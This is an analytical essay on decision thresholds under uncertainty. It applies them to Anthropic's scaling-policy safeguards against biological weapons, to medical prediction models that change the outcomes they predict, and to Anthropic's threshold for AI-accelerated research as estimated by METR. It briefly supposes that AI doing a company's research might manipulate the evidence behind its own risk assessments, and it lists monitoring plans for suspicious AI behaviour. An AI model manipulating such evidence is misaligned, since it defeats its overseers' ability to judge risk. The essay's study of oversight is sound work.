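Suppose that the true risk is 4%, that harm costs 100, and that the safeguards cost 3 and are fully effective. Before the study, the developer pays 3 for safeguards. After it, the developer pays nothing for safeguards, but the expected harm is 4% × 100 = 4, so the better evidence has raised the expected cost from 3 to 4.

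A developer that minimised expected loss would compare its best estimate with the ratio of the losses, 3/100 (3%). It would make the opposite choice in both cases.

| | Early evidence | Better study |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 2% | 4% |
| Upper bound | 9% | 4.8% |
| Safeguards if the upper bound must be below 5% | on | off |
| Expected cost, if the true risk is 4% | 3 | 4 |
| Safeguards if the best estimate must be below 3% | off | on |
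| Expected cost, if the true risk is 4% | 4 | 3 |

The trouble comes from the gap between the 5% limit and the 3% cost ratio. A true risk between those figures is high enough to justify safeguards, but low enough that a precise study can put its upper bound below 5%. If the limit on the upper bound were 3%, the safeguards would have stayed on after both studies, and they could come off only when they were almost certainly not worth their cost. But this stricter limit would also put safeguards on many models that don't need them.

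The developer was still right to do the study. Suppose that, beforehand, there was a 60% chance that the true risk was zero, a 32% chance that it was 4% and an 8% chance that it was 9%, which averages 2%. If the study reveals the true risk, the developer removes the safeguards in the first two cases and keeps them in the third. The average loss is then 0.32 × 4 + 0.08 × 3 = 1.52, about half the loss of 3 from always keeping the safeguards, because most of the time there was no risk for them to reduce. The study makes things worse only when it finds a risk of 4%. Keeping the safeguards in that case too would reduce the average loss to 1.20.

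The rule allows this reversal, but Anthropic is not known to have made it. Its policy had no numerical bound that a narrower estimate could fall below, and the company kept its ASL-3 safeguards and continued to improve them.

### Why the burden falls on the developer

Rule-out standards still have a good defence. The developer has the model, the test results and the money to run more tests, so it is much better placed than the public to resolve doubts about safety. It also profits from the release. If it needed safeguards only once someone had demonstrated a danger, it could avoid them by testing less. A rule-out standard requires safeguards until the developer has ruled the danger out, which gives it a reason to test.

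The standard also suits dangers so severe that the decision threshold is too low for anyone to tell whether the probability exceeds it. A test might still clear a model by showing that it fails at a step every attacker must complete.

The argument for precaution is stronger because the safeguards turned out to be fairly cheap. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3 of the policy that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost to the company. It also said the policy had pushed it to build more accurate classifiers, and that some other companies had since adopted similar ones against biological weapons.

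### The zone of ambiguity

The same February 2026 announcement is also the best evidence against the standard, because in it Anthropic described how the rule had worked in practice. The company had found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but passing wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, and those results were ambiguous too, especially because stronger models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic called this situation a "zone of ambiguity".

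A quick test can become almost uninformative as AI systems get better at biology in general, even if its questions stay the same. Suppose that every dangerous model passes a test, along with 10% of harmless ones. Failing then clears a model, and passing multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 10. Once models improve, perhaps 90% of the harmless ones pass too. Failing still clears a model, but few models fail, and passing multiplies the odds of danger by only about 1.1.

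Slow studies have a different weakness. Active Site's laboratory trial with novices, for example, can't clear the models that developers released after it began.

In this zone a rule-out standard triggers safeguards for one model after another, whether or not any of them is dangerous. One objection is that the effort goes to risks that may be very small. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard alone to require roughly 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security, and they could have done other work. But a small probability of a very large loss can justify a lot of effort, and the expert forecasts of epidemics describe that kind of risk. The objection is stronger against the more demanding safeguards that would come next, which would require far more resources.

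Anthropic itself raised the other criticism of its policy, which is harder to answer. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would create agreement, because it could show other developers and governments its evidence and urge them to act. Instead it had to tell them it wasn't sure, and it acknowledged that this uncertainty weakened its case. Outsiders can learn little about a model's danger from a company's decision to add safeguards if the company would also have added them when it was merely unsure. A rule that makes one developer more careful can therefore make it harder to persuade the others, at least until someone has evidence of actual danger.

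### What version 3 changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known types of weapons, Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. Keeping them therefore no longer depends on whether the next test rules out a capability, which makes a reversal like the one in the example less likely.

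Under version 2.2, the test was whether the model had a dangerous capability. Version 3.0 also changed this test, recommending that developers make "a strong argument" that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Safeguards count towards that argument, so it covers the remaining risk of harm rather than capability alone, but it is harder to check. Anthropic conceded that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and proposed that independent bodies eventually judge the assessments.

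For its own models, Anthropic expects to meet this standard for known weapons but does not guarantee it. This is a weaker commitment than it made before. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Zvi Mowshowitz, an AI commentator, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He sees flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

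Anthropic argued that the old promise would have become impossible to keep honestly. Some protections at the higher levels might be beyond any single company, and the research organisation RAND had described its top standard for protecting models against theft as not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would defeat the purpose. The rewrite changed little in practice for the threshold that Opus 4 approached, because the safeguards stayed. The critics' point matters more for future models, because Anthropic previously had to stop when it could not rule out a danger and now has to publish its reasons for going ahead.

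Several smaller revisions followed. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic could pause development even where the policy did not require it (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Version 3.4, in July, required Anthropic to disclose, at a high level, when it leaves something out of the public version of a report.

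Version 3.3, in May, went further and rewrote the threshold for *novel* biological and chemical weapons. The February threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams to make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the few hundred or so specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle. The weapon now only has to be about as bad as COVID-19, but the AI has to be much more capable, because it must replace world-leading experts rather than help them.

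### The August 2026 report and the safeguards that were not running

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company wrote that its models may give significant help to the relevant groups but do not meet the new threshold for novel weapons. Under a rule-out standard with the February wording, that possibility would probably have been enough to trigger the threshold.

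Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worried that the narrower wording leaves out other routes to a novel weapon. He expects leading AI companies to move a line when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the line even if it hasn't. He accepted that a company must sometimes be able to loosen its rules, since otherwise it would never write strict ones, but he wanted a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending. He thought Anthropic's release decisions had so far seemed good, and noted that it had put very strict classifiers on biology in Mythos 5, one of its most capable models.

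Anthropic rated the overall risk from biological and chemical weapons as low but not negligible. Mowshowitz relays the rough figures behind its view of novel weapons:

- The chance that a given capable group tries to develop one is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that an attempt succeeds is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that someone then uses the weapon, or releases it by accident, is 5% to 20% per decade.

Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single group. The overall figures he reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times higher, as they would be if there were about ten such groups. Mowshowitz considers some of the inputs far too low, particularly the last.

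With a range this wide, the choice between a best estimate and an upper bound matters more than most improvements to the forecast could. The top of the range is 2% per decade and the geometric midpoint is 0.1%, so a rule based on the upper bound would treat the risk as twenty times larger than one based on the midpoint. Neither figure is the marginal risk from releasing a particular model.

The report disclosed that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on conversations between its models and the outside contractors it pays to rate their answers. This gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors could not have screened out even a low-skilled attacker. A software flag meant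 for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody noticed the gap.

Anthropic then had one of its models check every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the actual danger, but it also concluded that other undiscovered failures of this kind were now more likely.

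Anthropic also changed its February risk rating from very low to low, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls a quiet retroactive downgrade. The corrected estimate is surely better than the original, but it came four months after the company had closed the gap.

The rule-out standard had made Anthropic cautious about what its models could do, but the gap was in its safeguards. The example with the two studies assumed that safeguards prevent all of the harm. The classifiers prevented nothing in the contractors' conversations, and a more precise study of the models' knowledge of biology would not have revealed that gap.

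## Prognosis models: accurate about what happens, wrong about what the choice would change

A safeguard that works can make a danger look small, because the harm it prevented doesn't appear in the records. Doctors face the same problem because they often have to decide about a treatment using a model trained on patients who were already getting it.

In the 1990s, researchers built a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping that hospitals could safely treat low-risk patients at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* calls this "a true pattern in the data", since asthma patients did die less often. But *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) explains that this was because hospitals had often given them intensive care. Sending them home would have taken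 away the care that lowered their risk.

### Risk under current care and risk under each choice

The pneumonia model estimated each patient's chance of dying if doctors kept treating that kind of patient as they had before. To decide whom to admit, a hospital needs to know each patient's risk both in hospital and at home. Suppose an asthma patient has a 3% risk of dying in hospital and a 15% risk at home, while another patient has a 6% risk in hospital and 7% at home. A hospital relying on the model would send the asthma patient home first, although admission lowers that patient's risk by twelve percentage points and the other's by one.

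The rule for taking a precaution when p × L > C assumed that the precaution prevents all of the harm. Without that assumption, the rule is

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

where p₀ is the risk without the precaution, p₁ is the risk with it and L is the whole loss from the harm. A model trained on past records usually estimates p₁, or some mixture of p₀ and p₁.

Adding the treatment to the model as an input does not solve the problem. In a heart-risk model from New Zealand, a woman who smokes and takes blood pressure drugs has a predicted five-year risk of 11%. If a doctor changes only the entry for the drugs, the prediction falls to 8%. The drugs are probably not harming her. Doctors prescribe them to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises risk by itself and is not in the model.

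Using only treated or only untreated patients doesn't help either, because doctors had reasons for treating some and not others. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted how patients would do on a heart-lung machine. All 58 used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whom to put on it. *From algorithms to action* argues that larger datasets and better algorithms cannot solve this problem, because it concerns cause and effect.

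### Predictions that come true because doctors act on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can do harm and look more accurate as a result. In its hypothetical example, a medical centre gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the side effects are unpleasant, the centre decides to keep the treatment for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now treating the patients who don't benefit and turning away the ones who would.

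Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's record.

| | Predicted survival | Actual survival when everyone is treated | Actual survival under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 patients with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 50 patients with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Ten more patients in every hundred now die within six months. Researchers often judge such a model by its discrimination, which is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Discrimination rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the rule has widened the gap between the two groups. The Brier score also improves, from 0.24 to 0.22.

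A calibration check does reveal a problem, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survived. The usual response is to update the model. The updated model would correctly predict 20%, with a Brier score of 0.20, and treating these patients would look even more futile than before.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues study a simple setting with two kinds of patient, where doctors used to treat everyone or no one. They prove that if the treatment never makes either group worse, a rule that reserves it for patients with the better prognosis cannot reduce discrimination, however well or badly the model did on past data. When the treatment is effective, discrimination rises even if the rule does harm. This happens if everyone used to get the treatment, because patients with a poor prognosis lose it and do worse. Discrimination also rises if no one used to get it, but then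 the cause is a benefit to the patients who are now treated.

A helpful model can also seem to get worse. Suppose that, without treatment, half of a group has a 20% risk of a heart attack and half has a 5% risk. Doctors use a model to identify the high-risk half and give them a drug that cuts their risk to 10%. This prevents five heart attacks per hundred people in the whole group, but the model's discrimination falls from 0.67 to 0.59 and it now overestimates the risk of the treated half. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might stop using the model.

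Their other theorem concerns calibration. For each kind of patient,

new risk − old risk = (change in the share treated) × (effect of treatment on risk)

A model that was calibrated before doctors used it predicts patients' risk under the old treatment decisions. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the risk has not changed, so either doctors treat these patients as they always did or the treatment has no effect on them. A model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has therefore not changed their outcomes. This may not hold with more than two kinds of patient, because gains and losses among people with the same predicted risk could cancel out.

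The evidence here comes from mathematics and simulation, not patient data. In the simulations, harmful models could gain more than 0.1 in discrimination even without extreme treatment effects. The closest real setting is probably the care of patients in a coma. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) describes how doctors may withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome, and the patient then dies. The prediction counts as correct even if the patient would otherwise have recovered.

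### PREVENT and people who never took a statin

Heart-risk calculators have a milder version of the problem. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without the drug. But many of the people whose records were used to build the PREVENT equations started taking statins during the study period, and the equations do not fully account for this.

In *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, Lee and colleagues tested PREVENT and the older pooled cohort equations on 193,885 members of a Californian health plan. None had heart disease, diabetes or a recent statin prescription in 2013. Over the next ten years, 6,528 had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease, and 49% of the group filled at least one statin prescription.

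| Ten-year risk under PREVENT | Average estimate | Actual rate, everyone | Actual rate, no statin | Actual rate, at least one statin prescription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| 5% to 7.5% | 6.1% | 5.2% | about 9.2% | 3.8% |
| 7.5% to 10% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| 10% or more | 12.0% | 11.6% | 17.5% | 9.3% |

(Lee and colleagues print 8.2% where the table has 9.2%, but that lies outside their own confidence interval, and their other figures imply about 9.2%.)

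PREVENT's estimates were close to the actual rates for the whole population but too low for people who never took a statin. The old equations were more accurate for people who never took a statin than for the whole population. Where they predicted an average risk of about 8.7%, the actual rate was 8.3% in that group and 4.5% overall. Lee and colleagues conclude that doctors who rely on PREVENT alone may leave some high-risk people untreated.

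The concern is reasonable, but the study probably exaggerates it. Lee and colleagues sorted people by whether they filled a prescription before having a heart attack or stroke, and people who had either event early had little time to fill one. Van Geloven and colleagues warn about this error, known as immortal time bias.

This bias can be large. In a hypothetical study of 1,000 people, 100 have heart attacks, spread evenly over ten years. Half of the people plan to start a useless drug after five years, and the other half never plan to take it. Of the 50 heart attacks in the first half, 25 happen before the drug is due, so those 25 people count as never having taken it. The drug then seems to prevent most heart attacks, because the "drug" group has 25 among 475 people (5.3%) and the "no drug" group has 75 among 525 (14.3%).

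The rates for everyone allow a check that avoids this bias. About 73% of the people PREVENT placed between 7.5% and 10% filled a statin prescription. If they had all taken statins for the full ten years, and statins cut risk by a quarter, the actual rate of 8.1% would imply an untreated risk of

8.1% / (1 − 0.25 × 0.73) ≈ 9.9%

Few people took statins for that long, so the untreated risk was probably lower. PREVENT's average estimate for this group was 8.6%, which suggests it was at most about one percentage point too low, not five. The same calculation gives an untreated risk of at most 6.4% for the group with an average estimate of 6.1%. For the group where the old equations predicted 8.7%, it gives only about 5.5%, so those equations probably still overestimate the risk without statins. The error in PREVENT would matter mainly for people just below the treatment threshold.

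### When an ordinary estimate is good enough

Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, think that critics of ordinary prediction models go too far. Their example is OxMIV, which estimates the one-year risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness. Clinicians can offer people at high risk extra help, such as treatment for substance misuse or more frequent visits, on top of their usual care, so their risk under usual care is the right starting point. If the extra help cuts risk by a quarter on average, a 20% risk falls by about five percentage points and a 4% risk falls by one.

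This works when the choice is whether to add something that helps different people to a roughly similar degree. It fails in the radiotherapy example because the centre was taking away a treatment, and that treatment helped only one group.

Seyedsalehi and colleagues also point out problems with estimating the risk under each choice. Without a trial, researchers have to measure everything that affects both who gets the treatment and how patients fare, and they can never be sure that they have. They also cannot observe what would have happened to the same patient under the other choice. The estimates needed for the decision can therefore be much less certain than an accurate prediction of what will happen.

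### Removing a safeguard that seems unnecessary

An AI developer that watches how people misuse its model while safeguards are running is estimating the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. That estimate is useful for deciding whether to add a safeguard, but it is a poor guide to whether to remove one.

Suppose a developer uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, and correctly estimates that its model has a 0.1% chance of enabling serious harm each year. The classifiers cost 1 unit a year, and a serious harm would cost 100. Since 0.1% is well below the cost ratio of 1%, the developer might conclude that the classifiers aren't worth keeping.

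But 0.1% is p₁, the risk with the classifiers. If the classifiers stop a share e of the harms that would otherwise occur, the risk without them is p₁/(1 − e).

| Share of harms the classifiers stop | Risk with them | Risk without them | Expected harm prevented per year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | remove |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | remove |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | remove |
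| 95% | 0.1% | 2% | 1.9 | keep |
| 99% | 0.1% | 10% | 9.9 | keep |

The classifiers are worth keeping if they stop more than about 91% of the harms. A more precise estimate of the 0.1% would barely help the developer decide, because that figure is the same in every row. The table assumes that the same number of people would try to misuse the model with or without the classifiers. If more people tried once they knew the classifiers were gone, the risk without them would be higher than the table shows.

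In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Claude Fable 5 blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Whether this was wise depends on what people can do with the answers they now get, and a low rate of harm before the change is weak evidence about that. In September, the company said it had stopped scientists from using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*) and had strengthened the safeguards on such research in its latest models (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, 2026). These attempts are a good reason to strengthen safeguards, and it would be a mistake to remove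 them later just because no attack had followed.

### Finding out what would happen without it

The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a prediction model to some randomly chosen doctors and not to others, then comparing how the two groups' patients do. A developer could similarly loosen a safeguard for a random sample of users and count how often they obtain dangerous answers. But catastrophes are too rare to count this way, and the trial would put many people at risk who never agreed to take part. Laboratory trials such as Active Site's are safer for the public, but they take months, and novices who volunteer for a study may behave very differently from people planning an attack.

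Staged release is easier to run. The developer removes the safeguard for a small group of vetted users first and includes more people if nothing goes wrong. But vetted users are the least likely to cause harm. The gap in Anthropic's classifiers that The Next Web reported was in effect an accidental staged release, and the lack of clear misuse by contractors is weak evidence of what the public would do. A developer that compares misuse before and after each stage also has to allow for anything else that changed, such as the model becoming more capable.

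Developers can also test a model with its safeguards removed, as Anthropic did when it assessed its models against its biological weapons threshold. This is fairly quick and exposes nobody outside the company to the risk, as long as no one steals the unprotected version. The tests measure what an attacker could do with the model but not how many people would try.

The developer can estimate part of that missing number from its records of blocked requests. Suppose the classifiers stop 20 serious attempts a year, and tests suggest that each would have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm. The classifiers then lower the yearly chance of serious harm by about 2 percentage points, worth 2 in the example, and the developer should keep them. If each attempt's chance is 1 in 10,000, the reduction is only 0.2 points, and the classifiers' drawbacks outweigh it. The developer therefore has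 to find out which chance is closer to the truth, and it cannot do that by counting the harms that occur while the classifiers are on.

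## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research: an estimate that lands on the line

Unlike the harm a safeguard prevents, progress in AI leaves a record that a company can measure. In 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its models were speeding up its own research enough to require stronger protections. Its threshold was a doubling of the pace, and the main estimates were very close to double.

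The worry behind the threshold is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more. If that happened quickly, other dangerous capabilities could arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

### What counts as a doubling

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is for the company's models to become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

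- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at least twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that the company has sustained without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research or engineering is plausibly a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

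Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to having 9 times as much computing power, a year at double the pace is equivalent to having 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

Anthropic has had a threshold for AI research since October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it liked.

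Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and replaced both levels with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity might not double the pace, because researchers may still have to wait for computing power. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the pace of progress, compared with what it would expect without AI's help.

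The July revision dealt with another case, in which progress would have slowed without AI and AI's help merely keeps it steady. Under the April wording, this could count as a doubling. Anthropic decided that it should not, and added the comparison with its fastest past progress.

The table applies each wording to three invented cases, all of which meet the other conditions. A pace of 1 is the fastest the company has sustained without AI.

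| Case | Pace without AI | Pace with AI | February | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers get twice as much done, but computing power limits progress | 1 | 1.3 | unclear | not met | not met |
| AI makes up for a slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | unclear | met | not met |
| AI doubles the pace | 1 | 2 | met | met | met |

The April change removed an ambiguity, but the July change made the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic's reason was that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and a steady pace may not accelerate. That is sensible if speed is the only concern. But the policy also calls for strong safeguards at this level because AI might by then be doing much of the research behind the company's own risk assessments, and might manipulate the evidence. This could happen in the second case as easily as in the third. Anthropic acknowledged in July that the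 threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### From a staff survey to 1.97

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR, which reviewed the argument in May, thought the survey showed little either way. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had found that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had reported the model automating a whole field. It urged Anthropic to add more leading indicators, which change before the results appear in finished models.

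Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) recounts that Anthropic used such indicators in its August report and said they pointed to an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". According to SiliconANGLE, the company was less confident than before that it was below the threshold. One reason, Webull reports, was that Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to saturate, so they no longer registered improvements in the models.

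The unpublished version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

"Less than a factor of 2" describes 1.3 as accurately as it describes 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording placed the estimate below the threshold but omitted how far below, which was the more useful fact for anyone deciding how urgently to prepare.

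In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not.

### How fast Anthropic was going by October

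On the same day, METR released a broader study of the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

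The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. More data of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval but would not show which analysis is right. The index may also reveal little about messier work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

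Outsiders cannot check the rest of the case. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR added that much of it could be interpreted in several ways.

Even an exact figure of 2 would not have settled whether Anthropic had met its threshold, because the cause of the acceleration matters too. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that about 80% of it came from AI. If the causes add up, other factors had raised the pace from 1 to 1.2 and AI had raised it from 1.2 to 2. AI had then multiplied the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. Since the July wording requires double the pace *without* AI, Anthropic would have needed to reach twice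 1.2, or 2.4. On this reading, a person could accept METR's estimate and still think Anthropic was below the threshold.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), read the same evidence differently and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. It is also hard for outsiders to check what caused a jump in capability. In a passage reproduced in *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic attributed an earlier jump to human researchers, and admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public.

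Anthropic changed its position within days. On 2 November, it said in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, which said that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. On 10 November, it amended the prospectus again to say that it *had* met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the last two statements can both be true, since the system card is about one model and the amendment is about where the company's research is heading.

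### What the line does to the estimate

A company should respond to an estimate of 1.97 almost as it would to 2.03, but a line at 2 puts them in different categories. The line also puts 1.3 and 1.97 in the same category, although a company at 1.97 has much more reason to worry.

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is so wide that an estimate just above or below 2 is weak evidence of which side the true pace is on. Suppose this is a 95% range, the errors are symmetric in proportional terms, and nothing else is known about the pace. The midpoint is then about 1.97, the same as the figure METR calculated from the August report. The table gives the chance that the true pace is at least 2 for three estimates, first with METR's precision and then with an error half as large.

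| Best estimate | Chance of at least 2, with METR's precision | With half the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2% | less than 0.01% |
| 1.97 | 47% | 44% |
| 2.03 | 53% | 56% |

Halving the error would give researchers a much better measurement, but it would barely help someone who only wants to know whether the pace is above 2. If the best estimate stayed at 1.97, the error would have to be about 28 times smaller to bring the top of the range below 2. That would take more than 700 times as much data, assuming the errors were independent and averaged out. If the estimate had been 1.3, METR's existing precision would have been just enough to keep the range below 2.

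Whether the threshold has been met therefore depends on how sure Anthropic has to be. If it had to rule out a doubling, as it once had to rule out dangerous biological capabilities, a range reaching 3 would trigger the threshold. If it goes by its best estimate, 1.97 falls short. Under the policy, the threshold is met when Anthropic "determines" that it is, but the policy doesn't specify how probable a doubling must be. So two people with the same evidence can agree about the pace and still disagree about whether the threshold has been met.

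A threshold is not a problem in itself when there are only two options, because a wrong choice very close to a well-placed threshold does almost no harm. But Anthropic uses the factor of 2 as a sign that self-improvement has begun, and nobody has shown that extra precautions also start to be worthwhile at that point. Precautions also come in degrees, so a company can hire more security staff, record more of its research and monitor its models more closely without waiting for a doubling.

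A simple model shows the loss from having only two levels of precaution. Suppose the pace is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 3, and the loss is the square of the gap between the actual pace and the pace the company has prepared for. The company prepares for a pace of 1.5 below the line and 2.5 above it. At 1.97 it is underprepared by 0.47, and at 2.03 it is overprepared by the same amount. Even if it measures the pace perfectly, its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083.

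With four evenly spaced levels, the average loss falls to about 0.021. A company that adjusts its precautions continuously, using estimates that are typically off by 0.2, has an average loss of 0.2² = 0.04, which is lower than that of the company with perfect measurements and only two levels. The numbers are invented, and real precautions are harder to adjust, but the example shows that adjusting precautions more finely can reduce losses more than improving the estimates. Anthropic's policy notes that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

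### Measuring research that has already happened

Benchmark results lag behind a company's research, because the company can test a model only after doing the research that went into it. A precise measure of past progress can therefore mislead the company when it makes decisions about current work.

Suppose the pace of research rises steadily from 1 at the start of January to 2.5 at the end of December, passing 2 at the end of August. At the end of December, a perfect measurement of the past twelve months gives the average, 1.75, so the company appears to be safely below the line. If the rise continues, the twelve-month average doesn't reach 2 until the end of February, six months late. If it also takes three months to turn research into a model and test it, the delay is nine months.

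More data can make this worse. If the pace had been 1 throughout the previous year, averaging over two years would usually give a narrower interval, but the estimate would fall to about 1.4. An indicator of the current pace that was off by up to 0.5 in either direction would give a value between 2 and 3 in December. It would be much less precise than the average, but it would lead to the right answer.

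Lagging indicators can also overstate the current pace of progress if a burst has already faded. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, so part of the measured increase may not have continued. But public data appears to have understated Anthropic's pace, because released models reflect older research. Mowshowitz reports that adding the company's newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

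In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. The word "expect" in the threshold addresses this problem by letting the company act on a forecast before benchmarks show the acceleration, as it did on 10 November.

But a forecast is harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish. Leading indicators also have problems, as METR's criticism of the staff survey showed. Lagging indicators are not getting easier to use either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

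### What depended on the crossing

Crossing the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. GovAI describes the company's commitment at this level as pursuing the relevant goals in its safety roadmap, a public list of planned improvements. Anthropic plans to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems;
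- examine its models systematically for harmful tendencies;
- get better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, put together.

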